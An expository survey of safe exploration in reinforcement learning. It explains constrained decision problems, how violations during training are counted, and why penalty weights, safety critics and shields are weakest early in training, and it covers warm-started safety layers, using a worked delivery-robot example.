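# Keeping an agent safe during training, before it has learned to obey its constraints

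## Learning by trial and error under a constraint

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without letting the errors do unacceptable harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, observes what follows, and learns to prefer actions that turned out well. Engineers who want such a program to respect a safety requirement usually add a safeguard. Many safeguards learn from the same experience as the program, so they work worst early in training, when experience is scarce and mistakes are common. Engineers can train the safeguard beforehand, use one that needs no learning, start from pessimistic assumptions, or have a person block dangerous actions. Comparing these remedies requires a precise definition of respecting a requirement, because researchers have used the phrase in several different ways.

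### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building, along a corridor that passes the top of a staircase. The program that drives it is the *agent*. Twice a second, say, the agent receives a description of the situation, the *state*, which consists of the robot's position, speed and sensor readings. It chooses an *action*, such as turning left or speeding up, which leads to a new state. It also receives a number, the *reward*, perhaps ten points for a delivered parcel and a small deduction for every second on the way. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and one trip from the loading bay to a delivery is an *episode*. The agent learns by changing its policy to raise the average total reward per episode. An average is needed because the same policy earns different totals on different trips, since wheels slip and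 people step out of doorways.

At first the agent has no information about what its actions do, and it can learn only by trying them, which is called *exploration*. The quickest route may run beside the staircase, for example, but the robot has to try it to find out. A common method, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Another, R-max, treats little-known states as if they gave the highest possible reward, which draws the agent towards them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither method makes any attempt to avoid danger. If the robot makes twenty decisions beside the top step, with ε at 0.1 and one direction in four leading over the edge, it has about a 40 per cent chance of falling on each trip, however good the rest of its policy is. R-max may be worse, because it draws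 the robot towards places it has never been, including the foot of the stairs.

None of this need matter in a simulator, where most reinforcement learning has taken place. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) note in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that a faithful simulator or a very large fixed record of past data makes safe exploration unnecessary. It becomes necessary again in *online training*, where the agent learns from actions it takes in the environment itself, whether it starts from nothing or refines a policy produced in a simulator. The obvious example is robotics, where real attempts use up time, equipment and human supervision, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI*, and a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to carry on.

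### The constrained decision problem

The simplest way to keep the robot away from the stairs is to deduct points for going near them, but it is hard to choose how many. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), adds that a designer cannot check before training what collision rate a given fine will produce. A fine that is too small makes the agent unsafe, while one that is too large may keep it from learning anything.

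Their alternative keeps danger out of the reward and gives it a number of its own, the *cost*. For the delivery robot, let every time step spent in a marked strip along the top step cost 1, and every other time step cost 0. The designer then picks a *limit*, d, on the total cost per episode. Write J_R(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns per episode, and J_C(π) for the average total cost it incurs. The problem is now:

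maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Learning by trial and error under a constraint can be modeled as a constrained Markov decision process, a formalism that Altman developed in the 1990s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many versions discount the future by multiplying rewards and penalties t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that distant events count for less. The designer chooses an outcome, such as a tolerable collision rate, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that achieves it.

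Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a cost for entering the strip does not protect a child sitting on the landing. Ray and colleagues respond to the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour. They argue that people can teach an agent costs by example, just as they teach it rewards, and that a rule against striking humans carries over between tasks in a way that a reward for assembling widgets does not. This seems right, but it only addresses what the constraint should be. An agent can still breach a perfectly written constraint many times while learning to obey it.

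### Which policy has to meet the limit?

The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d applies to a single policy. An agent in training uses a series of policies, π_1, ..., π_K, one for each of K episodes, and the literature contains three different requirements for that series.

- **The final policy meets the limit:** J_C(π_K) ≤ d.
- **The average over training meets the limit:** the mean of J_C(π_1), …, J_C(π_K) is at most d.
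- **Every episode meets the limit:** J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k, starting with the first.

Suppose the robot is limited to two time steps in the strip per trip, and training lasts 10,000 trips. It averages 30 steps in the strip over the first 500 trips and half a step over the remaining 9,500. Its final policy is comfortably within the limit, and so is its average over all of training, 1.975 steps, even though it averaged 15 times the limit during the first 500 trips.

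Much published work on safe reinforcement learning concerns only the final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that an algorithm can return, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, a nearly optimal policy with zero violation. This guarantee does not cover the episodes used to find that policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to safety during training. Its algorithm spends an initial phase estimating how the environment behaves, and after that, with high probability, every policy it runs is safe. Total violation therefore stays below a fixed amount however long training continues. But policies in the estimation phase may be unsafe, so a robot training beside a staircase could still fall during that phase.

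To measure safety across the whole of training, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, ρ_c, which is the sum of all costs divided by the total number of time steps. The average episode met the limit d if ρ_c × T_ep ≤ d, where T_ep is the average episode length. In their own tests, across 18 tasks, they compared PPO, a standard algorithm, with a version that adjusts a penalty on cost during training. By the end of training, the adjusted version exceeded the limit by only about 3 per cent as much as plain PPO did, but its cost rate over the whole run was still about a quarter of plain PPO's. Part of the difference between these two figures is harmless, since the cost rate also counts cost that the limit allows. Ray and colleagues concede that a long run can average away a bad beginning, and that a run that swings between recklessness and caution can score the same as a steady one.

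Theorists call this defect *error cancellation*. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations over K episodes. A weak total sums J_C(π_k) − d, so negative terms offset positive ones. A strong total sums only the positive terms. For the delivery robot, the weak total is −250, which looks like perfect compliance, and the strong total is 14,000. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) state that they do not regard cancellation as safe in practice and give an algorithm whose strong total grows only in proportion to √K, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains that such a bound ensures low violation in *most* episodes. This is an improvement on the weak total, but the exceptions may all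 fall at the start.

Only requiring the constraint to hold in every episode rules out a bad start to training. Yang and colleagues use this requirement to distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general, since it means that all the intermediate policies must be safe, as well as the last. They also close a loophole by forbidding the experimenter to halt an episode just before something goes wrong. They require every state the agent visits to satisfy the constraint, which is stricter than J_C(π_k) ≤ d because that condition limits only an average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise deals with constraints that must hold with probability 1, even during training.

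### Average cost and catastrophe

So far the cost has been time spent in a marked strip. A little of that is tolerable, but a fall down the stairs is much more serious. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit on the average cost per trip is 0.001. A policy that sends the robot down the stairs once in every thousand trips meets this limit exactly, and over 10,000 trips it produces ten falls. The robot could land on somebody in any of them, even though the average cost is within the limit.

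*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) distinguishes between soft and hard constraints. A positive limit on average cost suits soft constraints, such as those on battery use and wear, where some cost is acceptable. Where any cost means catastrophic failure, the paper argues, no amount is acceptable and the limit should be zero. Yet the usual limit in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for testing these algorithms, is 25 per episode. If each unsafe time step costs 1, an agent can act unsafely in every episode and still stay within the limit. *SB-TRPO* itself aims only to make the final policy safe, and assumes that training happens somewhere violations can do no harm.

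A limit on the *probability* of any violation falls between a limit on the average and an outright ban. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, shows how to obtain such a limit from an ordinary average-cost constraint. The method assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, where δ is the largest acceptable chance of a violation in an episode of T + 1 time steps. An episode with N unsafe steps then has a total cost of N − δ, so keeping the average total at or below zero keeps the average of N at or below δ. Since N is a whole number, the chance that it is 1 or more cannot exceed its average, so that chance is also at most δ. With discounting, this holds only approximately, and the error vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. A policy can also meet the probability limit while violating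 the average-cost constraint. For example, if δ is 0.01, a policy that enters danger in one episode out of a thousand but stays there for fifty steps has an acceptable violation probability of 0.001, but its average N of 0.05 is too high.

When the limit is zero, the two tests are equivalent, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if they practically never occur. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists another variant, in which total cost must stay under a positive limit with probability 1. This variant still suits a budget better than a catastrophe, which is an irreparable violation that is unacceptable even once. Banning catastrophes from the first episode is the hardest version of the problem, and perhaps too strict to meet literally, since outside a simulator some unlikely sequence of events can nearly always break the machine.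 People who want a ban often accept a very small δ instead.

### Where the question came from

The term "safe exploration" dates at least from 2008, when *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, set out to define the problem for industrial plant. Its test case was a simplified gas turbine, in which more fuel gives more power but also causes a humming in the combustion chamber that can wreck the machine. The paper called a transition *fatal* if its reward fell below a threshold, and a state *supercritical* if no policy starting from it could guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. Many of the turbine's states had acceptable current rewards but were already supercritical. The delivery robot is in such a state when it is still on flat ground but rolling towards the stairs too fast to brake. A safeguard therefore has to account for later states as well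 as the present one.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) challenged the assumption of *ergodicity*, which theoretical guarantees for exploration generally required. Ergodicity means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually undo every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore defined a safe policy as one from which the agent, recalled at an arbitrary moment, could return home with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check. Ray and colleagues later objected that reversibility is the wrong test because it also excludes good irreversible actions, such as a delivery robot handing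 over a parcel.

In 2015, García and Fernández surveyed the field in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They defined safe reinforcement learning as maximising return while maintaining reasonable performance or respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Under this definition, a method can qualify by making the agent safe only after training. They found that most methods that changed the agent's objective were designed to produce a safe final policy, with little attention to safety during training.

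A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* extended the question beyond robotics, listing safe exploration alongside problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that engineers can often program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They thought it unlikely that anyone could list every possible failure in advance for an agent running a power grid, which is much of the reason researchers turned to safeguards that learn.

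### Safeguards that learn

Three mechanisms are common. A *penalty weight* λ, also called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The agent maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), while the algorithm raises λ when measured cost is above the limit and lowers it, never below zero, when cost is under the limit. A *safety critic* is a learned estimate of how likely an action is to lead to a violation, which the agent can consult before it acts. A learned *shield* checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. A *blocker* is a related classifier trained to imitate a human supervisor's decisions to stop an action. The penalty weight responds to costs the agent has already incurred, while the critic, shield and blocker learn from examples of danger that somebody or something has to supply.

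## Why learned safeguards are weakest at the start of training

Before its first episode, an agent has incurred no costs and no one has had to stop it. Safeguards that learn from costs or interventions therefore start with no information. How long this lasts depends on the safeguard, and it is easiest to work out for the penalty weight.

### A penalty weight that starts at zero

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost J_C and changes the penalty weight by the rule

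λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η, the step size, is a small positive number that sets how fast the weight moves.

Suppose the delivery robot may now spend 5 time steps per trip in the marked strip, so d = 5, and that it has two routes. The short route runs along the top of the stairs, earning 50 points per trip and spending 20 time steps in the strip. The long route earns 20 points and avoids the strip. Let η be 0.01, start λ at 0, and update λ every 100 trips. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the robot already knows how many points each route earns and how long it spends in the strip. The robot picks the route with the higher value of J_R − λ(J_C − d), and takes the long one if they tie.

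The short route scores 50 − 15λ and the long one 20 + 5λ, so they are equal when the weight λ is 1.5. Each batch on the short route adds 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 to λ, so the robot changes course only after ten updates. By then it has made 1,000 trips along the stairs, each at four times the limit.

| Batch of 100 trips | λ before | Route | Cost per trip | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stairs | 20 | 0.15 |
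| 2 | 0.15 | stairs | 20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.35 | stairs | 20 | 1.50 |
| 11 | 1.50 | long way | 0 | 1.45 |
| 12 | 1.45 | stairs | 20 | 1.60 |
| 13 | 1.60 | long way | 0 | 1.55 |
| 14 | 1.55 | long way | 0 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 1.50 | long way | 0 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 1.45 | stairs | 20 | 1.60 |

In this example, the robot has information from the first trip that the short route breaks the limit, but it takes that route anyway because the penalty for breaking the limit is still close to zero.

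Unless the weight falls to zero along the way, it equals η multiplied by the running total of J_C − d. The weight can reach 1.5 only when that total reaches 1.5/0.01 = 150, so the rule itself leads to some early violation. An engineer could start λ at 1.5 or higher, but would have to guess the right value. A milder breach lasts longer. If the short route cost 10 instead of 20, the two routes would tie at λ = 3 and each batch would add only 0.05, so the robot would keep to the stairs for 60 batches. *EigenSafe* (2025), which presents a method for estimating how likely a system is to stay safe, describes the same growth in a working algorithm, whose penalty weight rose during training until it was large enough to enforce the constraint.

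A larger step size shortens this phase. With η at 0.15, a single batch on the stairs raises λ to 2.25, and the robot changes route after 100 trips. The weight then swings between 0.75 and 3, which does no harm here because the robot can switch routes at once. A neural network changes its policy gradually, so a weight that moves too fast will overshoot before the policy catches up. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, found that raising the weight's step size could degrade performance dramatically. They recommend making it much smaller than the policy's own step size. That is sensible for a steady run, but it prolongs the period in which the weight is too small to make the agent obey the constraint.

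### Oscillation around the limit

From the twelfth batch onwards, the robot repeats a cycle of one batch on the stairs and three on the long way round. A batch on the stairs raises λ by 0.15 and one on the long way round lowers it by 0.05, so λ can hold steady only if about one batch in four is on the stairs. Over a cycle, the average cost is exactly 5 and the average reward is 27.5. No other mixture of the two routes gives a higher average reward within the cost limit.

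Yet every fourth policy has a cost of 20, so whether the final policy meets the limit depends on when the engineer stops training. The early excess also keeps the average high for a long time. After 10,000 trips, the robot has used the stairs in 33 of 100 batches, and its average cost over the whole run is 6.6.

Real training runs also oscillate, partly for this reason and partly because the policy and the weight adapt at different speeds. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe a "dual-lag" effect, in which the agent behaves unsafely while the weight is small and too cautiously once the weight has grown large. The problem is worse when the algorithm uses a second neural network to learn a separate weight for every state. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, the standard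 update then causes severe oscillations. They instead train the network towards a fixed target at each step, as in ordinary supervised learning.

### Critics, shields and blockers without examples

A safety critic has a different difficulty, because it must learn which actions are dangerous. Before training, its estimates depend on its network's random initial weights. It then adjusts them to fit the robot's first trips, and if nothing goes wrong on those trips, it learns to predict that nothing will. Suppose the robot's early policy makes it fall down the stairs once in a thousand trips. There is about a 61 per cent chance that the first 500 trips include no fall, in which case a critic that fits them perfectly will rate every action as safe.

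The critic still misses danger after the first fall. Critics commonly learn by moving the estimate for one state towards the estimate for the next, so high risk estimates spread backwards from the accident one state at a time. The edge of the top step gets a high estimate first, then the position just before it. If a robot is moving too fast to brake in time, the estimate needs to be high several positions earlier, and until it is, the critic will approve actions that make a fall certain.

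The agent's own choices make the problem worse because it looks for actions with high reward and low estimated cost. Among equally dangerous actions, it will tend to pick those whose cost the critic has underestimated. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, measured this bias by comparing a critic's estimates with the costs that followed. In navigation tasks, where robots had to reach a goal among hazards and costs were sparse, the critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agents broke the limit both in training and in tests. Li and colleagues concluded that, where costs are sparse, the underestimate was the main bottleneck and how the agent explored mattered less. Their own exploration method restricts each exploratory step according to its estimated cost. It assumes those estimates are accurate, and they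 acknowledge that it does not effectively control cost early in training.

A learned shield has the same problem because it needs examples of both safe and unsafe actions. A blocker gets its examples from a human supervisor. If the supervisor has watched 200 trips and never had to intervene, all of the blocker's labels are "allow", and the simplest way to fit them is to allow everything. Labels also come only from places the agent has been. If a supervisor has stopped the robot ten times at the main staircase, those labels do little to make the blocker stop it at a loading dock.

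All this happens while the agent is at its most erratic. Engineers often set ε, the probability of a random action, close to 1 at first and lower it as training proceeds. The robot's chance of falling on each trip is 99.7 per cent at ε = 1, about 40 per cent at ε = 0.1 and about 5 per cent at ε = 0.01. The random phase supplies the failures a critic needs to learn from, but the critic can use them only after they have occurred. By the time the critic is accurate, the agent takes far fewer random actions for it to catch.

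### The early peak in training runs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared several safeguards on six simulated tasks, and reported the share of unsafe time steps both at the end of training and over the whole run. The table gives their figures for two tasks. In one, the agent balances a pole on a cart while keeping its angular speed within bounds. In the other, a four-legged robot called an ant runs forward under a speed limit. Recovery RL hands control to a separate recovery policy when its safety critic rates an action as too risky. The Unrolling Safety Layer, which the same researchers devised, combines a fixed penalty with a critic that corrects each action before the agent takes it.

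| Share of unsafe steps (%) | Cart-pole, end | Cart-pole, whole run | Ant, end | Ant, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 12.89 | 20.01 | 95.34 | 62.56 |
| Penalty weight | 0.03 | 9.05 | 27.17 | 8.01 |
| Recovery RL | 0.10 | 16.63 | 15.10 | 8.25 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 0.00 | 1.77 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

On the cart-pole, the penalty weight produced an almost perfectly safe final policy, but the agent broke the constraint in about 9,000 of its 100,000 training steps. Recovery RL's final policy was also nearly flawless, but it did worse over the whole run, breaking the constraint at a rate not far below that of an agent with no safeguard. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues name errors in the critic's estimates as the main factor limiting Recovery RL's effectiveness.

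The ant shows the opposite pattern, with more unsafe steps at the end than on average, probably because an untrained ant cannot run fast enough to break a speed limit. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues found that none of the methods they compared with their own could make a simulated humanoid walk fast enough to reach the unsafe speed, so it recorded almost no violations. Unlike falling down a staircase, these dangers take skill to reach. Violations come when the agent gains that skill before its safeguard has learned to prevent them, which may be some way into training.

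*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an apparent counterexample, a method whose episode costs stayed near zero throughout training, in runs with five random seeds per task. The result shows that an early peak in costs is not inevitable in every task. However, eight of the tasks come from a suite of speed-limit problems, where the low early costs may be partly due to untrained agents moving slowly.

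*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) shows a clear early peak in violations. Its method gives the agent a running count of how much safety cost it can still incur in the episode, and starts training with a stricter limit that is relaxed step by step. On a task of swinging up a pendulum, both versions of the method kept violations low "except for an initial burst". A stricter starting limit made the burst smaller but did not remove it.

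Li and colleagues trained simulated cars for 512,000 steps in each of three traffic scenarios. At a junction without traffic lights, a penalty-weight method with a faster-reacting update had 4,969 collisions and departures from the road during training, against 1,123 for their own method. In 2,000 test drives afterwards, the car trained with their method had 12 collisions and left the road twice. These are single training runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but the gap between training and testing is large for every method. The training counts probably understate the early problem, because they leave out the first 5,120 steps. The same is probably true of the figures from Belouadah and colleagues, who start counting how often a method breaks the limit only after the first 30 per cent of training.

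### Penalties that act before the limit

One early remedy was to make the weight react faster. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel treated the update as a control engineering problem. As Sootla and colleagues explain, the usual rule corresponds to *integral* control, which responds to the sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues added a *proportional* term, which responds to the latest error, and a *derivative* term, which responds to how the error is changing, to give what engineers call PID control. The derivative term can raise the weight while cost is climbing towards the limit.

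In the delivery example, a proportional term of 0.1 × (J_C − d) would add 1.5 to the weight after the first batch, so the robot would take the long way round after 100 trips instead of 1,000. But after one safe batch the term turns negative, the weight drops back to zero, and the robot returns to the stairs. Only the running sum can keep the weight high when cost is below the limit, and that sum still grows only through violations. A policy that changes gradually would not switch back and forth like this, so PID control helps more in practice than it does here.

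Belouadah and colleagues refined the idea of an immediate correction. Their method adds a second penalty whenever cost exceeds the limit, and scales it by how sharply cost responds to a change in the policy. Where the response is steep, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. The extra penalty disappears when the agent is within the limit, so it does not change which permitted policy is best, but it also cannot correct the agent until a violation has begun.

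The usual penalty weight is a "post-violation" remedy, in the words of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. They replace it with a *barrier*, a penalty that begins inside the limit and grows steeper as the agent approaches it. Write g for J_C − d, which is negative when the agent is within the limit. The penalty is

φ(g) = −(1/τ) log(−g) for g ≤ −1/τ²,

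and a straight line of slope τ beyond that point, where τ is a positive number the designer chooses. The slope of φ plays the part of the penalty weight. With τ = 2, it is 0.1 when cost is 5 below the limit, 0.5 when cost is 1 below, and 2 from a quarter of a point below the limit upwards. An earlier barrier method used the logarithm alone, which has no value once g is positive, so the agent had to start with a policy that already met the limit. The straight section removes that requirement.

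With τ = 2, the barrier gives the delivery robot's short route a score of about 18.8 and the long way 20.8, so the robot chooses the long way from the first trip. With τ = 1, the short route scores 34 and the long way 21.6, so the robot takes the stairs for ever. The designer therefore still has to choose the size of a fine. A large τ is safer in this example and reduces how much the barrier can distort the best solution, but it makes the penalty rise more abruptly near the limit.

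Yang, Wang and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots with speed limits, running each experiment six times. They gave the agent a small extra reward for exploring near the boundary. For the HalfCheetah robot, the cost limit was 450. Their method averaged 432 (95 per cent confidence interval ±16), while a standard penalty-weight method averaged 515 (±294). In two navigation tasks, their method's cost stayed under the limit throughout learning, while most of the alternatives fluctuated. They also argue that penalty-weight methods' total violation exceeds their method's by an amount that grows without bound as training continues.

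That is good evidence against oscillation, but weaker evidence about the first episodes, because a barrier acts on the *measured or estimated* cost. The robot in the worked example had the correct cost for both routes. A robot that has never been near the stairs, or whose critic assigns them a low cost, will calculate that it is far inside the limit and receive almost no penalty. Preemptive penalties remove the delay between learning about a danger and responding to it, but the agent still has to learn that the danger exists.

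### The case for tolerating early violations

Many researchers consider early violations acceptable, and some of their reasons are good. Often the public will be exposed only to the final policy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues state that they aim to learn a safe policy "instead of refusing any safety violations during the training". If the training takes place in a simulator, the 9,000 unsafe steps on the cart-pole waste only computing time.

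Another reason is that an agent may have to violate its constraints to learn how to obey them. Sootla and colleagues work on *model-free* learning, in which the agent neither has nor builds a description of how its environment behaves. They argue that such an agent will almost certainly have to visit unsafe regions to learn a safe policy, so avoiding violations completely is "next to impossible". They call the initial burst of violations "an inevitable reality" of their approach and see no way to avoid it without further assumptions about the environment.

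Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that enforcing constraints strictly during training can make the final policy worse. In their example, an agent on a small grid must cross a river to reach a goal and may step on at most five river squares, exactly the number on the straight path. Two standard algorithms trained under this limit from the start learned to stay where they were. Both learned to cross when the limit started looser and tightened during training.

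The same idea worked in a harder setting. Shperberg and colleagues trained a simulated car on three tasks in a crowded environment, relaxing the limit for the first 95 per cent of 10 million steps and enforcing it for the rest. Their best schedule tightened the limit only after the agent's performance had settled. Compared with enforcing the limit throughout, this schedule raised the final return of a penalty-weight algorithm by 40 to 900 per cent, depending on the task, and the resulting policies met the limit. The other algorithm, which is designed to keep each policy update within the limit, improved by 15 to 80 per cent, but its policies broke the final limit with or without the relaxed phase.

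Loosening a limit early in training can also leave the agent with a policy that breaks it later. In a second grid, the agent was allowed to step on only one river square, but there was a dry path around the water. Under strict training, the agent found that path. When the limit was loosened and then tightened at a fixed pace, the agent still broke the rule at the end, presumably because it had learned to wade and could not unlearn it in time. The schedule that responded to the agent's performance avoided this. So the benefit of loosening the limit early depends on the task and on how the limit is tightened again.

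### Irreversible harm and harm to other people

These arguments depend on the early violations being tolerable. Shperberg and colleagues limit their proposal to cases with a safe training period or an accurate simulator, and accept that critical safety constraints may need strict enforcement. They give the example of rescue workers who must finish a task within three minutes in freezing water, and who practise in warmer water that they can tolerate for fifteen. The trainees exceed the three-minute limit, but the warmer water doesn't cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent.

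Suppose that each time step in the strip beside the real staircase carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall. The penalty weight takes effect only after 1,000 trips, which include 20,000 such steps, so the robot falls twice on average before then. If a fall wrecks the robot, training may end before the safeguard has begun to work. If the robot lands on someone, a good final policy does not undo the harm, and the people it later keeps safe may not be the ones who were hurt during training.

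Some agents must nevertheless learn in such places. Li and colleagues give the examples of driving in mixed traffic and advising on health care, because simulators reproduce other drivers and patients imperfectly. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on cautious policy updates, therefore makes total cost during training the primary objective of safe exploration. It adds that the agent should avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce an episode with a very high one.

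The claim that early violations are unavoidable applies only to an agent that starts with no usable knowledge of what is dangerous, as Sootla and colleagues make clear. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead gives the agent a cautious policy already known to be safe. The algorithm tracks cost during each episode and switches to the cautious policy when continuing would risk exceeding the cost limit. Under the paper's assumptions, every training episode, including the first, then stays within the limit with high probability.

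How well a tutoring program protects its first students can depend on which kind of safeguard covers each harm. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) presents a program that chooses what to teach next and earns reward when students stay engaged. It could harm students by learning to keep them busy without teaching them anything. The program may offer a topic only if the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite is above a threshold. This rule gives forbidden topics a probability of zero whatever the policy's parameters are, so it applies as fully to an untrained policy as to a trained one. Other requirements, such as making measurable progress, are limits on average cost that the policy has to learn to meet. The prerequisite rule would fully protect the first student if the mastery estimates were right, but that student would have no such assurance of making progress.

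## Warm-starting: training the safeguard before the agent goes online

Engineers can train a safeguard on examples of danger before the agent acts in the real world. The examples may come from a simulator, records of past accidents, or demonstrations in which somebody makes the machine fail on purpose. Starting online training with a policy or safeguard prepared this way is called a *warm start*. The agent may still have to visit unsafe regions to learn about them, as Sootla and colleagues argued, but a warm start moves those visits to where they do no harm. If the delivery robot has fallen down a simulated staircase a thousand times, its safety critic can rate the top step as dangerous before the real robot leaves the loading bay.

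### Why a trained policy is not enough

Developers can warm-start the policy, the safeguard or both. Warm-starting only the policy is not sufficient. A robot that has learned in a simulator to take the long way round instead of the stairs will do so at first, but online training is meant to change the policy, and a reward for fast deliveries may well change it in favour of the stairs. The robot also keeps exploring, so an occasional random action can still send it down the stairs.

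*Offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past data, often penalises a policy for departing from the behaviour in that record. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) drops this penalty when online training begins, because it may hinder the robot from adapting. *SLowRL* (2026) instead restricts fine-tuning to a very narrow family of changes to the network. This was enough to adapt a jumping policy trained in simulation to a real robot, but the restriction does not distinguish dangerous changes from safe ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that starting from offline data is "not a loophole around safety", since the requirements of online training apply as soon as the policy collects new data. A warm-started safeguard can meet those requirements better because it keeps checking actions while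 the policy changes.

### A safety layer trained on random actions

An early version of this idea warm-started only the safeguard. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, let the agent begin with a random policy and aimed for no violations at any point in training. They had in mind machines such as data-centre cooling units, where sensors measure the dangerous quantity directly. Write c(s) for that quantity, perhaps a temperature or the closeness of a wall, and C for its limit. Before the agent started learning, they trained a small neural network, g, to predict how an action a would change the quantity in one time step:

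next value ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

Because the prediction is linear in the action, a short formula gives the smallest correction that keeps the predicted value within the limit. When the policy proposes a, the *safety layer* carries out a − k g(s) instead, where

k = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)·a − C) / (g(s)·g(s))).

Suppose the staircase begins 10 metres along the corridor and the limit is 9.5 metres. The robot is at 9.2 metres and proposes to travel at 1 metre per second for the next half-second, which would take it to 9.7 metres. Since g is 0.5, k is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the layer cuts the speed to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 metres per second. The robot then ends the half-second at exactly 9.5 metres. If the proposed action is already safe, k is zero and the layer does not change it. The formula assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time.

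Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks. In two of them a ball followed a moving target inside a bounded region, and in the other two a spaceship flew to a target between walls. They then trained some agents with the layer, some without it, and some with a penalty for going near the walls instead, trying six widths for the penalised zone. With the layer, they counted no violations in any of ten runs on any task. With the penalty, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every width. The layer also sped up learning. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target reliably, because crashes kept cutting the other agents' episodes short.

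However, the layer looks only one step ahead. If the robot is rolling too fast to stop within half a second, the correction comes too late. Dalal and colleagues therefore started the corrections early. The ball could safely travel between 0 and 1, but the layer began to correct it when it left the range from 0.1 to 0.9. They acknowledge that the approach suits physical systems in which an adjustment takes effect within one or a few steps, and that the general problem may be intractable.

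### Safety Q-functions

To look further ahead, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, pre-trained a safety critic, which they called a safety Q-function. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E stands for an average over what may happen. Without discounting, Q would be the probability of eventual failure. With the paper's default settings, the discount factor γ is 0.7 and the agent rejects actions rated above 0.1. A certain failure six steps away scores 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and the agent rejects the action. At seven steps the score is about 0.08, and it accepts. At two decisions a second, the delivery robot would have about three seconds' warning.

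Pre-training happens where failures are tolerable. The agent discards actions that the critic rates as too risky and favours those just under the threshold, which concentrates its experience near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The critic learns from recent episodes of this filtered policy. If it learned from all the agent's experience, it would rate even cautious steps as dangerous, because the random policy at the start of training so often followed them with reckless ones. In the second phase, the agent learns a harder task with the filter still in place. If the critic rates every sampled action as too risky, the agent takes the least risky one.

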